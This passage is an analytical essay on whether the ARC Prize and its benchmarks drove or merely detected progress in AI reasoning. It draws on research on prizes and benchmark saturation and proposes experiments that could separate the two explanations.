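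ARC Prize also described its first two tests as a "useful scientific canary" for progress in reasoning. A canary in a mine warns of gas but doesn't produce it, so to the extent that ARC was a canary, its scores rose because AI was improving anyway. A test can both detect progress and encourage it. There is good evidence that ARC detected reasoning models early, but that evidence doesn't show that ARC helped create them.

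*ARC Prize 2025* concludes that the most valuable tests come from teams committed to driving progress, who identify flaws and give people an incentive to fix them. That describes what the founders were trying to do, but doesn't establish that they succeeded. The report does not estimate how fast AI would have improved without them.

Independent assessments are mixed. Vahdati and colleagues write that the 2024 prize "catalyzed rapid progress", but they support this only with the number of teams and the winning score. They also say they can't determine whether larger models score higher because they reason better or because of contamination and tuning to the test. They ask whether the field is closing the gap or "merely masking it with scale". If it is only masking the gap, the prize led to faster gains in scores but little improvement in reasoning.

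That suspicion has weakened since they wrote, because high scores have become cheap. The survey records that the cost of a high score on ARC-AGI-1 fell from about $4,500 per puzzle to about $12 in a year, though it attributes much of the fall to models making fewer attempts in parallel. By July 2026, according to Alberto, GPT-5.6 scored over 90% on both grid tests at a negligible cost per task. A model could hardly do that by trying everything, but it could with a lot of practice.

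### Research on prizes and tests

Economists have studied prizes for much longer than AI researchers have. *Inducement Prizes and Innovation* (Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas, 2012) examines the awards that the Royal Agricultural Society of England offered for farm machinery and other inventions between 1839 and 1939. The prizes attracted many more entries and seem to have improved the quality of patents granted around the same time.

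Part of their study avoids the problem of lucky timing. For some years, the society chose its prize categories by strict rotation, so a type of machine got its turn whether or not it was about to improve. The effect on patents was especially clear under this scheme. The researchers also concluded that the extra invention wasn't simply effort moved from elsewhere, and that medals mattered more than money.

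The evidence from nineteenth-century farm machinery makes it more plausible that the ARC Prize had an effect on open teams, for whom recognition was often worth more than the prize. It is weaker evidence of an effect on companies that were already spending billions of dollars on the same technology. Farm machinery also differs greatly from AI, and its inventors couldn't generate huge numbers of practice tasks as AI developers can.

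Publishing a test without a prize often has no effect. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott et al., 2022) covers 3,765 benchmarks for computer vision and language. Many never came into wide use. Scores on a large share of the others quickly approached the maximum, and progress often came in sudden bursts. ARC-AGI-1 resembled the little-used benchmarks until 2023 and the popular ones after that. The study doesn't establish whether popularity causes progress, since researchers may adopt a test because they can already see how to improve scores on it.

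### Evidence that would settle it

The companies could answer much of the question from their own records of when somebody first proposed training on puzzles like ARC's, what reason they gave, and how much practice material the company made. The most informative experiment would be to train two otherwise identical models, one with such material and one without, then test both on ARC and on unrelated problems. If the models differed only on ARC, the test would have served as little more than a target. The companies may already have run such experiments, since they routinely check what each part of their training data contributes.

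ARC Prize could test the open teams' progress more cheaply by replacing the language model in NVARC's published 2025 program with one from 2026 and running the program on the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks. If the score rose from 24% to 80%, better models would explain most of the year's progress, but if it rose only to about 30%, the contestants' own methods would. The new model would need some of the same preparation as the old one, but the code is public and a full contest run in 2025 used only about $50 of computing.

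Neither experiment would show what happens to a gap that nobody publishes. ARC-AGI-2 is the closest example, because its makers began work in late 2021 and kept the puzzles private until March 2025. Every system from those years that they later tested scored below 5%, and scores rose sharply only after publication. But reasoning models had arrived just six months before the launch, which weakens the evidence that publishing caused the rise. The puzzle format had also been public since 2019, so only part of the gap was private.

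A proper trial would need several gaps. Researchers could write a dozen tests of things that people do easily, randomly choose which to keep sealed, which to publish alone, and which to publish with a diagnosis or a prize, and then run every new model on all of them. Sending sealed puzzles to a company's computers would risk a leak, so the researchers might have to test only models they could download, or use a few fresh puzzles each time. With a dozen tests, they could detect only a large effect, and they would have to wait years for the answer.

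ARC Prize could get evidence sooner by testing models from the previous two years, many of which are still available, on ARC-AGI-4 before its planned launch in early 2027. If the newer models scored higher than the older ones, publication couldn't have caused that improvement, and the organisers could compare later progress with the earlier trend.
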